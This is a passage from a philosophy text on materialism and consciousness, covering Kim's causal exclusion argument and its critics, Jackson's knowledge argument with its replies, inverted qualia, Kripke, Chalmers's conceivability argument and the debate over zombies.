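6. *P*\* is not overdetermined in the way that the prisoner's death is.
7. An event that has a sufficient cause at a given time has no other, distinct cause at that time, unless it is overdetermined.
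8. So *M* and *P* do not both cause *P*\*. If *M* were the only cause, closure would be false, so *P* is the cause and *M* does no work.

Kim supported step 3 with everyday examples. Making a painting more beautiful requires changing the paint, and people get rid of headaches by taking aspirin, which acts on the body. Anyone who doubts the step can use the version about the hand instead. The hand's movement is already physical, so steps 4 to 8 apply to it directly.

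The argument shows only that if hunger is distinct from its base, it has no effects. Kim took this as a reason to reject non-reductive materialism. A materialist who identifies hunger with the neural state can deny step 5. Kim thought that we could reduce beliefs and desires to physical states through their causal roles. But in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005), he conceded that how an experience feels cannot be reduced in this way and probably has no effects.

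### Red, crimson and the pigeon

In *Mental Causation* (1992), Stephen Yablo replied that not all distinct causes compete. A pigeon that pecks at anything red will peck at a crimson tile. Being red and being crimson are different properties, since scarlet tiles are red too, but nobody thinks that the tile's being crimson prevents its being red from causing the peck. Red is a *determinable* and crimson is one of its *determinates*, meaning a specific way of being red. Yablo proposed that mental properties are related to physical ones as red is to crimson.

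He added that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, which means specific enough to bring it about but no more specific. The pigeon would also have pecked at a scarlet tile, so the tile's redness is a better candidate for the cause of the pecking than its crimson colour. Similarly, the woman would still have reached for the bread if a slightly different neural state had realized her hunger, but she would not have reached for it without being hungry. On this account, her hunger is a better candidate for the cause than the neural state.

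*Naturalism* points out that materialists who say this risk undermining their own argument. If hunger, rather than the neural state, causes the movement, then the movement has no complete physical cause. That conflicts with closure, which was their reason for being materialists. They can restate closure in terms of determination by law, as Papineau does. But a dualist can also use the reasoning about proportionality. If psychophysical laws link a non-physical hunger to several different neural states, the woman would still have reached if another of those states had occurred, and would not have reached without the hunger. Proportionality may therefore show that hunger is a cause without showing that it is physical.

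The comparison with colours is also imperfect. Crimson and scarlet differ in *how* they are red, but two neural states could differ in chemistry or wiring and still realize exactly the same hunger.

### Shared powers and harmless overlap

Sydney Shoemaker's answer relies on his view that hunger's causal powers are among those of the neural state that realizes it. If a salvo is fired at a prisoner and only one bullet hits and kills him, we can say both that the salvo killed him and that the one shot did. His death does not have two separate causes, because the shot is part of the salvo. Hunger would be related to the neural state as the shot is to the salvo, and it would cause the effects that we credit to the whole neural state.

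This removes the competition if hunger is nothing more than those powers. If the feeling of hunger is something more, as dualists think, Kim's question still applies to it.

Karen Bennett, in *Why the Exclusion Problem Seems Intractable* (2003), asked what makes something a case of overdetermination. With two soldiers, both of these claims are true:

- If the first had fired without the second, the prisoner would still have died.
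- If the second had fired without the first, the prisoner would still have died.

She proposed that an effect is overdetermined only if both claims of this kind are true, and not just trivially true because one cause could not have occurred without the other. For the woman's hunger and its physical base, one of the two claims is that the woman would still have reached if the base had occurred without the hunger. If "the base" means everything that guarantees hunger, it could not have occurred without hunger, so the claim is at best trivially true. If it means only some neurons firing, they could have fired without hunger, for example in a dish, but then no hand would have moved, so the claim is false. Either way, the movement does not count as overdetermined.

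Most dualists cannot make this reply. Chalmers thinks the complete physical base could have occurred without the feeling. If closure holds, the hand would still have moved in that case, so the claim is true and not trivial. Bennett's test therefore explains why a materialist can accept two causes but such a dualist cannot. *Naturalism* calls the dualist's case "strong" overdetermination and the materialist's case "weak" overdetermination.

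Kim could still reply that something can have to be present without causing anything. Necessitation dualists also pass the test, because on their view the brain state could not have occurred without the feeling. Materialists who use Bennett's reply therefore need a closer relation than supervenience between hunger and its base, such as realization.

### Would biological and chemical causes disappear too?

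Critics object that Kim's argument proves too much. Stomachs, enzymes and molecules also have physical bases. If hunger causes nothing because its physical base is already a sufficient cause, then by the same reasoning an enzyme causes nothing either. Critics conclude that we should reject an argument that implies digestion has no effects. Ned Block added in 2003 that, on Kim's reasoning, if physics has no bottom level, each level's causal powers drain away to the one below, and nothing causes anything.

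Kim's reply distinguishes *levels* from *orders*. Large things have causal powers that their parts lack, as a ten-kilogram table can have effects that none of its molecules can. Having parts arranged so as to weigh ten kilograms is a property of the whole table, and Kim counts it as physical. His argument concerns two orders of property in the same thing, such as a person's being hungry and being in the neural state that realizes hunger, rather than a whole and its parts. He also thinks that identities stop causal powers from draining down to lower levels. If being water just is being made of H₂O molecules, there are not two properties competing to cause the same effect.

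This reply works for chemical and biological properties that are identical with complex physical ones. But many biological properties, such as being an eye, seem to be multiply realizable in the way that hunger is. The eyes of insects and people are built quite differently. Kim has to say either that being an eye has no effects beyond those of the eye's particular structure, or that there are many separate physical kinds of eye. Neither claim is absurd, though biologists do explain things by saying that animals have eyes. Papineau's original argument avoids this problem. Applied to enzymes, it implies that events involving enzymes are physical events, which almost everyone already believes.

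### Parsimony

J. J. C. Smart's *Sensations and Brain Processes* (1959) argues for the identity theory without starting from closure. If sensations were something over and above brain processes, extra laws would have to connect the two. Smart borrowed Herbert Feigl's phrase "nomological danglers" for sensations attached to the rest of science by such laws. He found these laws hard to believe in because they would link a simple sensation directly to a huge arrangement of neurons, whereas the basic laws that physicists know concern simple constituents.

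Smart admitted that no experiment could decide between the identity theory and epiphenomenalism. He compared the choice to the one between the ordinary account of the Earth's past and the theory of the nineteenth-century naturalist Philip Gosse that God created the world recently, complete with fossils and other signs of a long past. No observation refutes Gosse's theory, but it is reasonable to reject it because it leaves unexplained so much that the ordinary account explains.

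Parsimony adds something the causal argument lacks, because it counts against both the epiphenomenalist, who denies that feelings have physical effects, and the dualist who accepts double causing. But Smart claimed only that simplicity decides the matter if the theories fit the facts equally well and there is no cogent philosophical argument for dualism. A dualist thinks that how hunger feels is a fact that the identity theory does not fit, and simplicity is no virtue in a theory if it comes from leaving something out.

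Non-reductive materialists gain less from parsimony than Smart did. Like dualists, they believe in mental properties that are distinct from physical ones, so they cannot simply claim to posit fewer properties. They have to argue that only basic properties count against a theory's parsimony, and that mental properties such as hunger require nothing beyond the physical ones. Dualists dispute the second claim.

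### Inference from scientific success

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also sets out an argument from method. It is rational to let the methods of natural science guide one's beliefs about what there is. Those methods lead to a materialist picture of the world. So it is rational to believe materialism. Daniel Stoljar, who wrote the entry, finds this at least as persuasive as the causal argument, though he warns that people in a largely materialist culture accept low standards of proof for materialism.

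The argument does not rely on an exclusion principle or any view about causation, so the disputes over double prevention and overdetermination do not affect it. It also does not require that anyone can derive psychology or economics from physics. Vicente notes that the hope of merging all the sciences into one has faded since Fodor's work on the special sciences, and that many philosophers now think the causal argument is the only good argument left for materialism. But a materialist can make the narrower point that scientists explained heat, lightning, heredity and digestion without adding a new basic ingredient for any of them.

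This record supports materialism about hunger only to the extent that hunger resembles the earlier cases. Each success explained what something does, such as how a substance heats its surroundings or how an organism passes on its features. The record is therefore strong evidence that scientists will solve Chalmers's easy problems, such as how hunger makes people seek food, but weaker evidence that they will solve his hard problem. A materialist may reply that vitalists also thought life was a special case until biochemists explained it. But the vitalists mostly doubted that physical processes could do what living things do, and Chalmers does not doubt that.

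## The knowledge argument

The knowledge argument against materialism builds on the suspicion that a scientist could explain everything hunger makes people do and still leave out how it feels. Its defenders imagine someone who knows every physical fact about an experience but has never had it, and ask whether that person would have anything left to learn.

### An archangel and a bat

In *The mind and its place in nature* (1925), Broad supposed for the sake of argument that the behaviour of every chemical substance follows from the particles in its atoms. He then imagined a "mathematical archangel" who can do any calculation and sees atoms as easily as we see haystacks. The archangel could work out that nitrogen and hydrogen form ammonia, that ammonia dissolves readily in water, and that it produces certain changes in the lining of the nose and the nerves behind it. But he could not know how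 ammonia smells, or that it smells at all, unless he had smelled it or somebody had told him.

Broad still thought that the chemistry determines the smell. In his view, one thing can completely determine another even if nobody could predict the second from the first. As far as he knew, silver chloride was an example. Anything that contains silver and chlorine in the right arrangement has the properties of silver chloride, but chemists had to examine samples to learn what those properties are. He thought that smells depend on particles through basic laws of this sort.

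Most bats find their way by shrieking and detecting the echoes. In *What is it like to be a bat?*, the American philosopher Thomas Nagel (1974) argued that we cannot tell what this is like for the bat. Imagining oneself hanging upside down in an attic only shows what it would be like for a human to behave like a bat. Creatures with very different senses can all grasp facts about brains, so human scientists can study a bat's brain as well as anyone. But only creatures sufficiently like bats seem able to grasp facts about what it is like to be one.

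Nagel also explained why the usual scientific examples don't help. Physicists got closer to what lightning is by setting aside how it looks to people, but setting aside how an experience seems to the creature that has it leads further away from the experience. He wrote that it would be a mistake to conclude that materialism is false, and concluded instead that nobody yet understands how it could be true.

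### Mary and Fred

Frank Jackson drew the stronger conclusion. *The Qualia Problem* (Jackson 1982), an abridged version of his paper *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, describes Mary, a brilliant scientist who must investigate the world from a black-and-white room through a black-and-white television monitor. She specialises in the neurophysiology of vision and learns all the physical facts about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes or the sky. She knows which wavelengths from the sky stimulate the retina, and how this eventually makes someone say "The sky is blue." Jackson thought it obvious that she learns something when she leaves the room and sees colours for the first time.

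In his other case, we are in Mary's position. Fred sees two colours where everyone else sees only red. They are as different to him as yellow and blue, so he sorts ripe tomatoes into the same two piles every time. We could learn everything about Fred's eyes and brain without learning what his extra colour is like. If surgeons could then give the rest of us an optical system like his, we would expect to find out.

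Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, set out the argument about Mary in this way, with small changes of wording:

1. Before her release, Mary knows everything physical there is to know about other people.
2. At that point there is still something about them that she doesn't know, because she learns it when she gets out.
3. So there are truths about other people that the physical story leaves out.

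"Physical" has a wide sense here. It covers everything in completed physics, chemistry and neurophysiology, and all the causal roles that brain states play.

The premises mention other people because Mary had never seen red, so there were no facts about her own experience of red for her to miss. A materialist can also agree that her brain changes when she sees a tomato. The problem for materialism is that other people's experiences had a feature all along that she didn't know about. The claim is that she didn't know what seeing red is like, whatever she could imagine. Jackson also thinks that more careful reasoning would not have helped. On leaving the room, Mary won't say that she could have worked it all out beforehand.

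The philosopher Paul Churchland objected that the argument proves too much. If a dualist lectured Mary over the same television about non-physical qualities of experience, she would still learn something on seeing a tomato, so the argument seems to refute dualism too. Jackson replied that black-and-white lectures could plausibly cover all of physics, whereas no dualist thinks that they could cover everything about how red looks. This is a good answer, but it shows that the argument relies heavily on the assumption that lectures can convey every physical fact.

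### From what Mary can deduce to what the physical facts fix

The knowledge argument starts from what Mary could know and, when materialism is stated as a supervenience claim, draws a conclusion about which worlds are possible. Alter (2007), in *Does representationalism undermine the knowledge argument?*, divides the argument into two stages. Its defenders first argue that nobody could deduce certain facts about consciousness from the complete physical truth, and then infer that materialism is false.

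Jackson argued that if complete physical knowledge is not complete knowledge, our world must differ from W(P), a world that matches ours in every physical respect and about which complete physical knowledge would leave nothing out. That difference cannot be physical, so he concluded that materialism is false of our world.

This reasoning works only if W(P) is possible. Some materialists deny that it is, because they think the physical facts guarantee how red looks in every possible world, even though Mary could not deduce how red looks from those facts. On their view, the case shows a limit on what can be deduced from the physical facts, but it doesn't show whether those facts fix how red looks. Broad had already distinguished deducing from fixing, although his connecting laws might hold only in worlds like ours, which would not be enough for materialism. A materialist can therefore resist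 Jackson by disputing either what Mary learns or what follows from her learning it.

### She would learn nothing

Daniel Dennett denied that Mary would be surprised. On his view, someone who really knew everything physical about colour vision could work out how coloured things look. He imagined Mary's captors trying to trick her by showing her a blue banana as her first coloured object. He thought she would notice at once that it was the wrong colour.

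The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* reports a survey in which 82 per cent of respondents said that Mary in her room would not know what it is like to see red. But Dennett argued that ordinary intuitions about a person who knows everything are worthless, so the survey is not evidence against his view.

A better objection is that the banana trick does not test whether Mary already knew how blue looks. If she notices her reactions to the banana and infers from them that she is seeing blue, she has used the sight of the banana to learn how blue looks, so she did not know it before. Dennett's argument requires that she could have worked this out in advance, which is hard to believe in general. A scientist whose visual system could not produce any visual experiences could presumably learn the same physical facts, and it is difficult to see how these would enable her to picture blue.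 The psychologist Knut Nordby, an expert on colour vision who saw no colours, was the nearest real case, though neither he nor anyone else has had Mary's complete knowledge.

### She gains abilities

Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis accepted that something important happens to Mary but denied that she learns a fact. In *What Experience Teaches* (1988), Lewis argued that knowing what an experience is like is being able to remember, imagine and recognise it. Someone can read everything about cycling and still be unable to ride a bicycle, and we don't conclude that the books left out a fact. Lewis also argued that materialism would be false if Mary gained a special kind of information. He thought we should prefer the ability account because it explains everything that the information was supposed to explain. That reasoning will mostly persuade people who already have grounds for being materialists.

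Jackson replied by imagining that Mary once heard a lecture on scepticism about other minds. After seeing her first tomato, she thinks she now knows what other people's experiences are like, then remembers the lecture and worries that she is generalising from one case. In the end she decides that she does know. Her abilities stayed the same while she went back and forth, so she must have been wondering whether she had learned a fact about other people.

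Earl Conee argued that the ability to imagine an experience is neither sufficient nor necessary for knowing what it is like. His character Martha is very good at visualising shades between those she has seen. She has never seen cherry red, but someone tells her that it is midway between burgundy red and fire red, both of which she knows. She can now imagine cherry red whenever she likes, but until she does, she doesn't know what it is like to see it. Conversely, a person who could not imagine colours at all would still know what green is like while staring at something green.

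Brian Loar's objection to the ability hypothesis seems to me the hardest to answer. People can think "if pain feels like *this*, then …" and draw conclusions, but what follows the "if" has to be something that could be true or false, which an ability can't be.

A further objection is that knowing how to do something is itself a kind of knowing that something is so. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson hold that knowing how to imagine red is knowing, of some way of doing it, that it is a way to imagine red. Stoljar, in *Lewis on Materialism and Experience*, thinks Lewis could answer this. Yuri Cath suggests one possible answer, that Mary already knew the relevant truth theoretically and now knows it practically. But then she has gained a new way of knowing an old fact, which is a different reply to Jackson from Lewis's.

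### She becomes acquainted with something

Conee replied that there is a third kind of knowledge, acquaintance, which is neither knowledge of facts nor skill. One can know many facts about a person without having met them. To know a quality of experience by acquaintance is to be aware of it in the most direct way possible, which is by having the experience. On this view, the redness of Mary's experience is a physical property of it. In her room she knew all the facts about that property, including when other people's experiences have it, and she becomes acquainted with the property itself when she has the experience.

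A defender of Jackson can accept all this and add that, once Mary is acquainted with the property, she can learn facts about it that she could not even wonder about before. Martine Nida-Rümelin's example of Marianna separates becoming acquainted with the property from learning such facts. Marianna also grows up without colours, but before going outside she moves to a room containing abstract paintings, red chairs and blue tables, where she cannot find out what the sky or a banana looks like. She is shown a red, a blue, a green and a yellow slide, and wonders which of these colours the sky looks to other people. She is already acquainted with all four colours, but only one of the four answers is right, and she learns which one only when she goes outside.

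Brie Gertler argued that if the quality of an experience is a physical property that scientists can study with instruments, materialists should explain why having the experience is the most direct way to know that quality. Property dualists can explain this, since they hold that the quality is nothing but how the experience feels.

### She learns an old fact in a new way

Most materialists favour the reply that Mary gains factual knowledge without learning of a new fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with John, who is in Amsterdam but has forgotten that he is John and thinks he is in Venice. He may still know that John is in Amsterdam. When he realises where he is, he learns something, but many philosophers would say that it is not a further fact about where anybody is.

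In Loar's version, Mary gains a new concept of experiences of red after her release, because she can now recognise them when she has them. The concept refers to a physical property of the brain, because that property triggers it. She already had a neurophysiological concept of the same property, but she could not have worked out by reasoning alone that the two concepts refer to the same thing. So she can learn that tomatoes give people experiences like *this*, even though the physical fact that makes her thought true is one she already knew.

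The main objection draws on cases in which one thing has two names. A person may know that the morning star is a planet without knowing that the evening star is, because she identifies Venus by two different properties, being visible in the morning and being visible in the evening. Similarly, if Mary identifies a brain property first by its physical description and then by how it feels, the feel seems to be a second property, and the materialist has to say whether that property is physical.

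Loar answered that Mary's new concept refers directly, with no second property in between. Joseph Levine and others doubt that this accounts for Mary's case. A capacity that a brain property triggers might operate without making anything present to the person who has it, whereas the look of red seems fully present to Mary when she thinks about it. Loar's reply does, however, explain why it seems to us that the physical facts could be the same while red looked different. If Mary's new concept and the physical one are independent, this will seem possible whether or not it is. Loar's opponents must treat the impression as an insight.

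### Her lessons left something out

We imagine Mary's lessons covering the kinds of facts we know about, such as facts about wavelengths, cones and neurons. Daniel Stoljar suggests that we may be ignorant of some physical facts from which she could deduce how red looks. To know everything physical, Mary would have to know these facts too, and we cannot say that she would then learn anything on leaving the room.

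Tom McClelland develops this into a dilemma for Jackson's defenders. If they have no reason to think that the missing facts would not settle how red looks, we should not trust the verdict about Mary. If they do have such a reason, it is enough to refute materialism without the Mary case.

The best response takes the second option. If Chalmers is right that physical facts concern only structure and that structure never entails experience, then further physical facts would not entail experience either. To avoid this objection, the missing facts must concern something besides structure, such as the hidden nature of mass and charge that Russellian monists believe in. So the case of Mary cannot refute Stoljar's reply, but the reply gives no positive reason to expect that such facts exist. McClelland also seems right that Mary's case adds little once the argument reaches this stage, though it does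 raise the question about structure vividly.

### Why Jackson changed his mind

In 1982 Jackson accepted that the qualities of experience have no physical effects. He later came to think that this undermined his argument. Jackson, in *Postscript on Qualia* (1998), reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Mary's change from not knowing what it is like to see red to knowing it has purely physical causes.
2. We should not hold opinions that go beyond what the best theory of their causes requires.
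3. So what Mary learns does not go beyond the physical facts.

Jackson had once used an example about newspapers to defend the claim that we can know about qualities that have no effects. A report in one newspaper can be good evidence that another carries a similar report, though neither report causes the other. He later replied that we can rely on this evidence only because we know that both reports come from the same event, and we know that because of the effects newspapers have had on us.

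He admitted that the maxim in step 2 was rough. A dualist who thinks, as Chalmers does, that we know our experiences by having them will say that the maxim does not apply to experiences. The reasoning also assumes that non-physical qualities have no physical effects, so dualists who believe in interaction can reject step 1. Even if the reasoning succeeds, it shows only that the knowledge argument contains a mistake, without identifying it.

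Jackson, in *Mind and Illusion*, traced the knowledge argument's mistake to our picture of what seeing red involves. He started from G. E. Moore's observation that when we try to describe an experience, we end up describing what it seems to be an experience of. Blurred vision, for example, is vision in which things look blurred. Jackson took this to show that how an experience feels is a matter of how it represents things as being, a view called representationalism. A person who believes in fairies represents the world as containing winged creatures, but nothing in the person has wings. Likewise, an experience can represent something as red without the experience, or anything else, having the striking quality that Mary seems to discover. If no physical property matches that quality, a materialist can say that nothing has it.

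The intuition about Mary still needs explaining. We usually have to gather a lot of information to learn facts about complicated relations, such as whether the weather in Chicago is typical for the time of year, whereas we can see at a glance that a thing is round. Jackson thinks colour vision is an exception. It quickly gives us information about very unobvious optical patterns, such as those that distinguish food from the surrounding forest, and so we take it to reveal a simple quality of the surface. No physical quality fits that description, so we conclude that the quality is non-physical.

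On this account, Mary enters a new kind of representational state when she sees the tomato. The state is rich in detail, and its details cannot be separated, since nothing can look a certain shape without looking some colour (counting black, white and grey as colours). It is also immediate, represents the tomato as acting on her, and has a distinctive role in changing her beliefs. Jackson claims that any state with these features has a feel. What she gains is the ability to recognise, remember and imagine that state, so he agrees with Nemirow and Lewis and faces Conee's and Loar's objections to them.

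Jackson's account of why Mary's case misleads us is ingenious, and it does not depend on the argument about causes. But when he first proposed the knowledge argument, he would have denied that having the five features is enough to give a state its feel. Mary could have learned in her room that other people are in states with all five features, and it is not obvious that she would then have known what those states are like.

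### Someone who has never felt hunger

Jackson said in 1982 that the same argument works for bodily sensations. Imagine a physiologist, Ruth, who has never felt hungry because of a congenital condition. She knows everything physical about appetite, including what AgRP neurons do and how semaglutide lowers people's ratings of their hunger. Her doctors then cure her, and she feels hungry for the first time. It seems about as clear as in Mary's case that she has learned something about what other people feel when they are hungry.

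So the argument has the same form, and it is no easier to get from "she could not deduce it" to "the physical facts do not fix it". But the case is less clean than Mary's, because Ruth has felt thirst, nausea and tiredness, and she knows that hunger is usually unpleasant, that it tends to grow, and that food relieves it. Like Martha with cherry red, she might get quite close to the feeling by combining others she knows. To rule this out, we would have to imagine somebody who has never had a bodily urge of any kind, which is much harder.

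After a large meal, many people find it difficult to imagine the feeling of hunger, yet we would not normally say that they have forgotten what it is like. If that is right, knowing what hunger is like does not depend on being able to imagine it at the time, and Lewis would have to rely more on the ability to recognise hunger when it returns.

Representationalism fits one part of hunger well, because hunger plausibly gives quick information about a complicated fact, the state of the body's energy stores. However, Jackson himself notes that doubts about Moore's observation centre on certain bodily sensations, since how much we dislike a pain is arguably part of how it feels. The same seems true of hunger. His treatment of redness is also hard to apply to hunger, because it is much harder to believe that nobody's hunger has ever had the unpleasantness it seems to have than to believe, as one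 just about can, that no tomato has the quality red things seem to have.

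## Zombies, inverted colours and the argument from conceivability

The cases of Mary and Ruth concern what someone could work out from the physical facts. A more direct attack on materialism is to describe a possible world where the physical facts are the same as ours and the experiences are different. Materialism implies that no such world is possible, so a single example would refute it. The example doesn't have to be actual, and hardly anyone who uses this argument thinks their neighbours might really lack experience.

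### Two kinds of double

The first kind of double is the zombie, which feels nothing. The woman's zombie double would still say "I'm starving" in the same tone of voice. Keith Campbell and Robert Kirk used such creatures against materialism in the 1970s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies*, G. F. Stout had already used the idea in 1931 to attack epiphenomenalism. Stout argued that if feelings have no effects, human bodies would still have built bridges and debated materialism in a universe where nobody ever felt anything. He thought common sense would find this incredible.

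The second kind of double has experiences, but different ones. John Locke suggested in 1689 that a violet might produce in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's, and that nobody would find out, because both men would call the violet blue. Modern versions usually swap red and green. When the woman's inverted double looks at the ripe tomato, she has the experience that the woman has when looking at a cucumber, but she calls the tomato "red".

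If zombies are possible, the physical facts don't fix whether anyone has experiences. If inverted doubles are possible, the physical facts might still guarantee that the woman sees some colour, but they don't fix which one. Either possibility would refute materialism, and so would an even smaller difference. In *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, Chalmers points out that the double's experience could differ only for a moment, by a slight change of shade at one point in the background.

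What a double refutes depends on how closely it matches the original. A double that matches only in behaviour refutes behaviourism, the view that having a mind is just being disposed to behave in certain ways. One that also matches in functional organisation, the causal relations among its inputs, inner states and outputs, refutes functionalism, which defines mental states by those relations. Many materialists accept that doubles of the first kind are possible, and some accept the second. To refute materialism in general, a double must match the original in every physical respect.

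### Could two people's colours be inverted?

Locke's case doesn't work for ordinary people, because the colours humans see are not arranged symmetrically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* describes several asymmetries. The most vivid yellows are lighter than the most vivid blues, so someone with those colours exchanged would say that the most vivid "blues" are the lighter ones. Dark yellow is brown, which looks like a different colour from yellow, whereas dark blue still looks blue.

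People can also distinguish more hues between blue and red than between yellow and green. Suppose, for illustration, that they can distinguish twelve shades in the first range and eight in the second. If someone's bluish reds all looked like yellowish greens, twelve shades would have to share eight experiences. Some shades that other people can tell apart would look the same to her, and a simple test would reveal this.

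The psychologist Stephen Palmer found three inversions that avoid the problem about light yellows, for example by exchanging black with white as well as blue with yellow. Other asymmetries, such as the one involving brown, still make it doubtful that such an inversion could go unnoticed by others. Philosophers have therefore imagined people who see only black, white and grey, or creatures whose colour experiences are perfectly symmetrical. David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon reply that no possible range of colour experiences is perfectly symmetrical.

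Sydney Shoemaker argued for undetectable inversion from a case that anybody would notice:

1. A man could wake up one morning and find that blood looks green and grass looks red.
2. He could learn to call blood "red" again, while remembering that it used to look different.
3. He could then forget how things used to look, and would behave like anyone else who had lost those memories.
4. If so, somebody could have been like this from birth.

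Dennett doubts the middle steps. If the man now names colours without effort and notices nothing strange, perhaps his experiences have gone back to normal, or perhaps he misremembers how blood used to look. Even if every step succeeds, the man's brain has presumably changed since the day before he woke up, so he isn't a counterexample to supervenience on the physical. The small differences between real people aren't counterexamples either. In a 1968 experiment, the light that looked green without any hint of blue or yellow ranged from 490 to 520 nanometres across 50 people. Differences in the lenses and pigments of people's eyes help explain this, as a materialist would expect.

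The asymmetries matter less for exact duplicates. The woman's physical double behaves exactly as she does in every test, so no test could reveal that its colours were inverted. But the asymmetries would make a complete exchange of red and green very odd. The double would sort the flowers into twelve shades while having only eight different experiences, so its judgements would no longer match how things looked to it. A dualist can say this is strange but possible, while a materialist will say it is impossible, and facts about human colour vision don't settle which is right.

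### Kripke on heat and pain

Kripke argued in 1972 that an identity theorist, who holds that pain is a brain process, must also hold that it could not have been anything else. Likewise, if "heat" and "molecular motion" name the same thing, that thing could not have failed to be itself, so heat is molecular motion in every possible world.

Kripke explained why it seems that heat might have been something other than molecular motion. He said we are imagining a world where something else gives people the sensations that heat gives us. That world is possible, but heat is still molecular motion there.

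The same explanation doesn't work for pain, because whatever feels like pain is pain. Philosophers' stock example of a brain process that might be pain is the firing of C-fibres, although these are really nerve fibres that carry pain signals to the spinal cord. With that example, Kripke's argument runs roughly like this:

1. It seems that pain might not have been C-fibre firing.
2. If a true identity seems that way, some possible situation is just like ours from the inside but makes the corresponding sentence false.
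3. Pain feels the same in that situation, so it really is pain. If the sentence is false there, then pain isn't C-fibre firing in that situation.
4. If pain isn't C-fibre firing in some possible situation, it isn't C-fibre firing in ours.
5. So pain isn't C-fibre firing.

Chalmers agrees with Kripke's general approach but rejects the second step. Suppose I give the name "Bill" to whatever colour quality is now at the centre of my visual field, and that quality is blue. "Bill is the quality of blue" is then a true identity, but it seems that it might have been false, since I could have been looking at something red when I chose the name. Yet anyone whose situation is just like mine from the inside is experiencing blue, so the corresponding sentence is true for them too. An identity theorist can therefore say that pain and C-fibre firing are related in the same way as Bill and blue.

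Kripke's argument also targets only the claim that pain is identical to a brain process. Chalmers's version applies both to this claim and to the view that the brain process realizes pain without being identical to it.

### Two ways in which water might not be H₂O

Chalmers relies on two-dimensional semantics, which evaluates a sentence at a possible world in two ways. We can treat the world as a way things could have been, given how they actually are, or we can suppose that it is our own world and ask what we should then believe. Putnam's Twin Earth, where the rivers contain XYZ instead of H₂O, shows the difference. The table gives the truth value of "water is H₂O" when evaluated each way.

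| If the liquid in our own rivers is | In a world with H₂O in its rivers | In a world with XYZ in its rivers |
|---|---|---|
| H₂O | true | true |
| XYZ | false | false |

Our rivers actually contain H₂O, so the top row shows what could have been the case. "Water is H₂O" is true throughout that row, because nothing else could have been water. In this sense, it is impossible for water not to be H₂O. Chalmers calls this ordinary metaphysical kind of possibility *secondary* possibility.

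For the other kind, we treat each world in turn as our own, which means reading the table diagonally from the top left. If our rivers contain H₂O, then water is H₂O, but if we found out that they had contained XYZ all along, we would conclude that water is XYZ. So "water is not H₂O" is true if the XYZ world is ours, and Chalmers therefore calls the sentence *primarily* possible.

Philosophers often give water as a counterexample to the idea that whatever we can conceive is possible. We can conceive that water is not H₂O, in the sense that reasoning alone cannot rule it out, yet it is impossible for water to be anything else. Chalmers replies that this is impossible only in the secondary sense. When we conceive of it, we are imagining something like Twin Earth, a possible world that we would describe wrongly if we said its rivers contained water.

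### Chalmers's argument

Let P again be the complete physical truth about our world, including that there is nothing further, and let Q be a truth about experience, for example that the woman in the kitchen feels hungry. The argument is:

1. "P and not-Q" is conceivable.
2. If "P and not-Q" is conceivable, it is primarily possible.
3. If it is primarily possible, then it is secondarily possible or Russellian monism is true.
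4. If it is secondarily possible, materialism is false.
5. So materialism is false or Russellian monism is true.

The argument also takes for granted that Q is true, which hardly anyone disputes.

"Conceivable" here means that even perfect reasoning could not rule out the hypothesis a priori. Someone who has never seen the proof of a difficult theorem may think its denial is conceivable, but a better reasoner could rule it out. The case of Mary is meant to support the first premise, since she can reason perfectly and still doesn't seem able to deduce what seeing red is like.

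The third premise is needed because materialism concerns secondary possibility. If experience worked like water, there might be a world that we would call a zombie world if it were ours, even though the woman's hunger couldn't really have been missing. Chalmers thinks the two kinds of possibility can't differ in this way for hunger, because anything that feels just like hunger is hunger. But they might differ for P. Perhaps "mass" refers to whatever property makes things resist acceleration in our world, and a different property does so in the zombie world. The zombie world would then not be a physical duplicate of ours, which leaves room for Russellian monism.

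One objection compares experience with the time of day. Somebody could know every objective truth about the universe without knowing that it is now eight o'clock. It doesn't follow that the time is a non-physical fact, and perhaps the same is true of the experience that zombies seem to lack. Chalmers replies by adding to P a statement of who and when the thinker is. This settles what time it is, but it still seems conceivable that somebody else is a zombie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The 2D Argument Against Materialism* likewise includes the thinker's present location in P. Chalmers adds that a historian who knows every physical fact isn't missing anything about what time it was when Mary saw red, but might still not know what seeing red was like for her. This reply seems right, because the thinker's location doesn't settle what anybody feels.

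### Are zombies conceivable?

One of Chalmers's arguments for the first premise starts from an example by Ned Block. Tiny people disable your brain and each does the work of one neuron, sending signals to the others by phone, while your body carries on as before. Chalmers needs to claim only that reasoning alone cannot settle whether the resulting system would be conscious, not that it would lack consciousness. If reasoning cannot settle this, it is hard to see why it could once we replace the tiny people with neurons. Some functionalists reply that reasoning can settle it, because they think anything organised in the right way is conscious by definition. Most philosophers find that definition implausible.

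*The Unimagined Preposterousness of Zombies* (Dennett 1995) argues that philosophers who claim to conceive of zombies imagine something less than a full duplicate of a person. They picture a creature that pulls its hand off a hot stove but doesn't dread the next burn. A real duplicate would dread it, at least in the sense of having inner states that do everything dread does. Dennett calls zombies that can reflect on their own states "zimboes". A zimbo would complain about pain, wonder why it has to hurt so much and be quite sure it was conscious. Dennett thinks that once we keep all this in mind, no difference remains between a zimbo and a person.

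Dennett compares consciousness with health. Nobody thinks we could take away an athlete's health while leaving every organ and ability exactly as it was, because "Health isn't that sort of thing, and neither is consciousness." The comparison is a useful warning, because people do picture zombies as a little robotic. But we know that health is nothing more than the body working properly, since that is roughly what the word means. The two sides disagree about whether consciousness is nothing more than a set of abilities. Chalmers can accept everything Dennett says about what zimboes do and still find it conceivable that they feel nothing.

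When the woman's zombie double says "I'm starving, and it feels awful", it is unclear whether its words are true, false, insincere or meaningless. Nigel Thomas argued that each answer creates problems. Chalmers thinks that a zombie's claim to be conscious is false, and that this is odd but not contradictory.

Robert Kirk, who helped to introduce zombies in 1974, now thinks that the idea contains a hidden contradiction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his argument, it goes roughly as follows:

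1. If a zombie world is conceivable, so is a world that adds experiences with no effects to the same physical events.
2. People in that second world would attend to their experiences, compare them and remember them, as we do.
3. Doing any of these things takes mental processing, in which one change causes another.
4. The experiences cause nothing, so all of the processing is physical.
5. Physical processes that merely produce the experiences, and match them in structure, don't put anyone in touch with them.
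6. So people in that world both are and are not in touch with their experiences.

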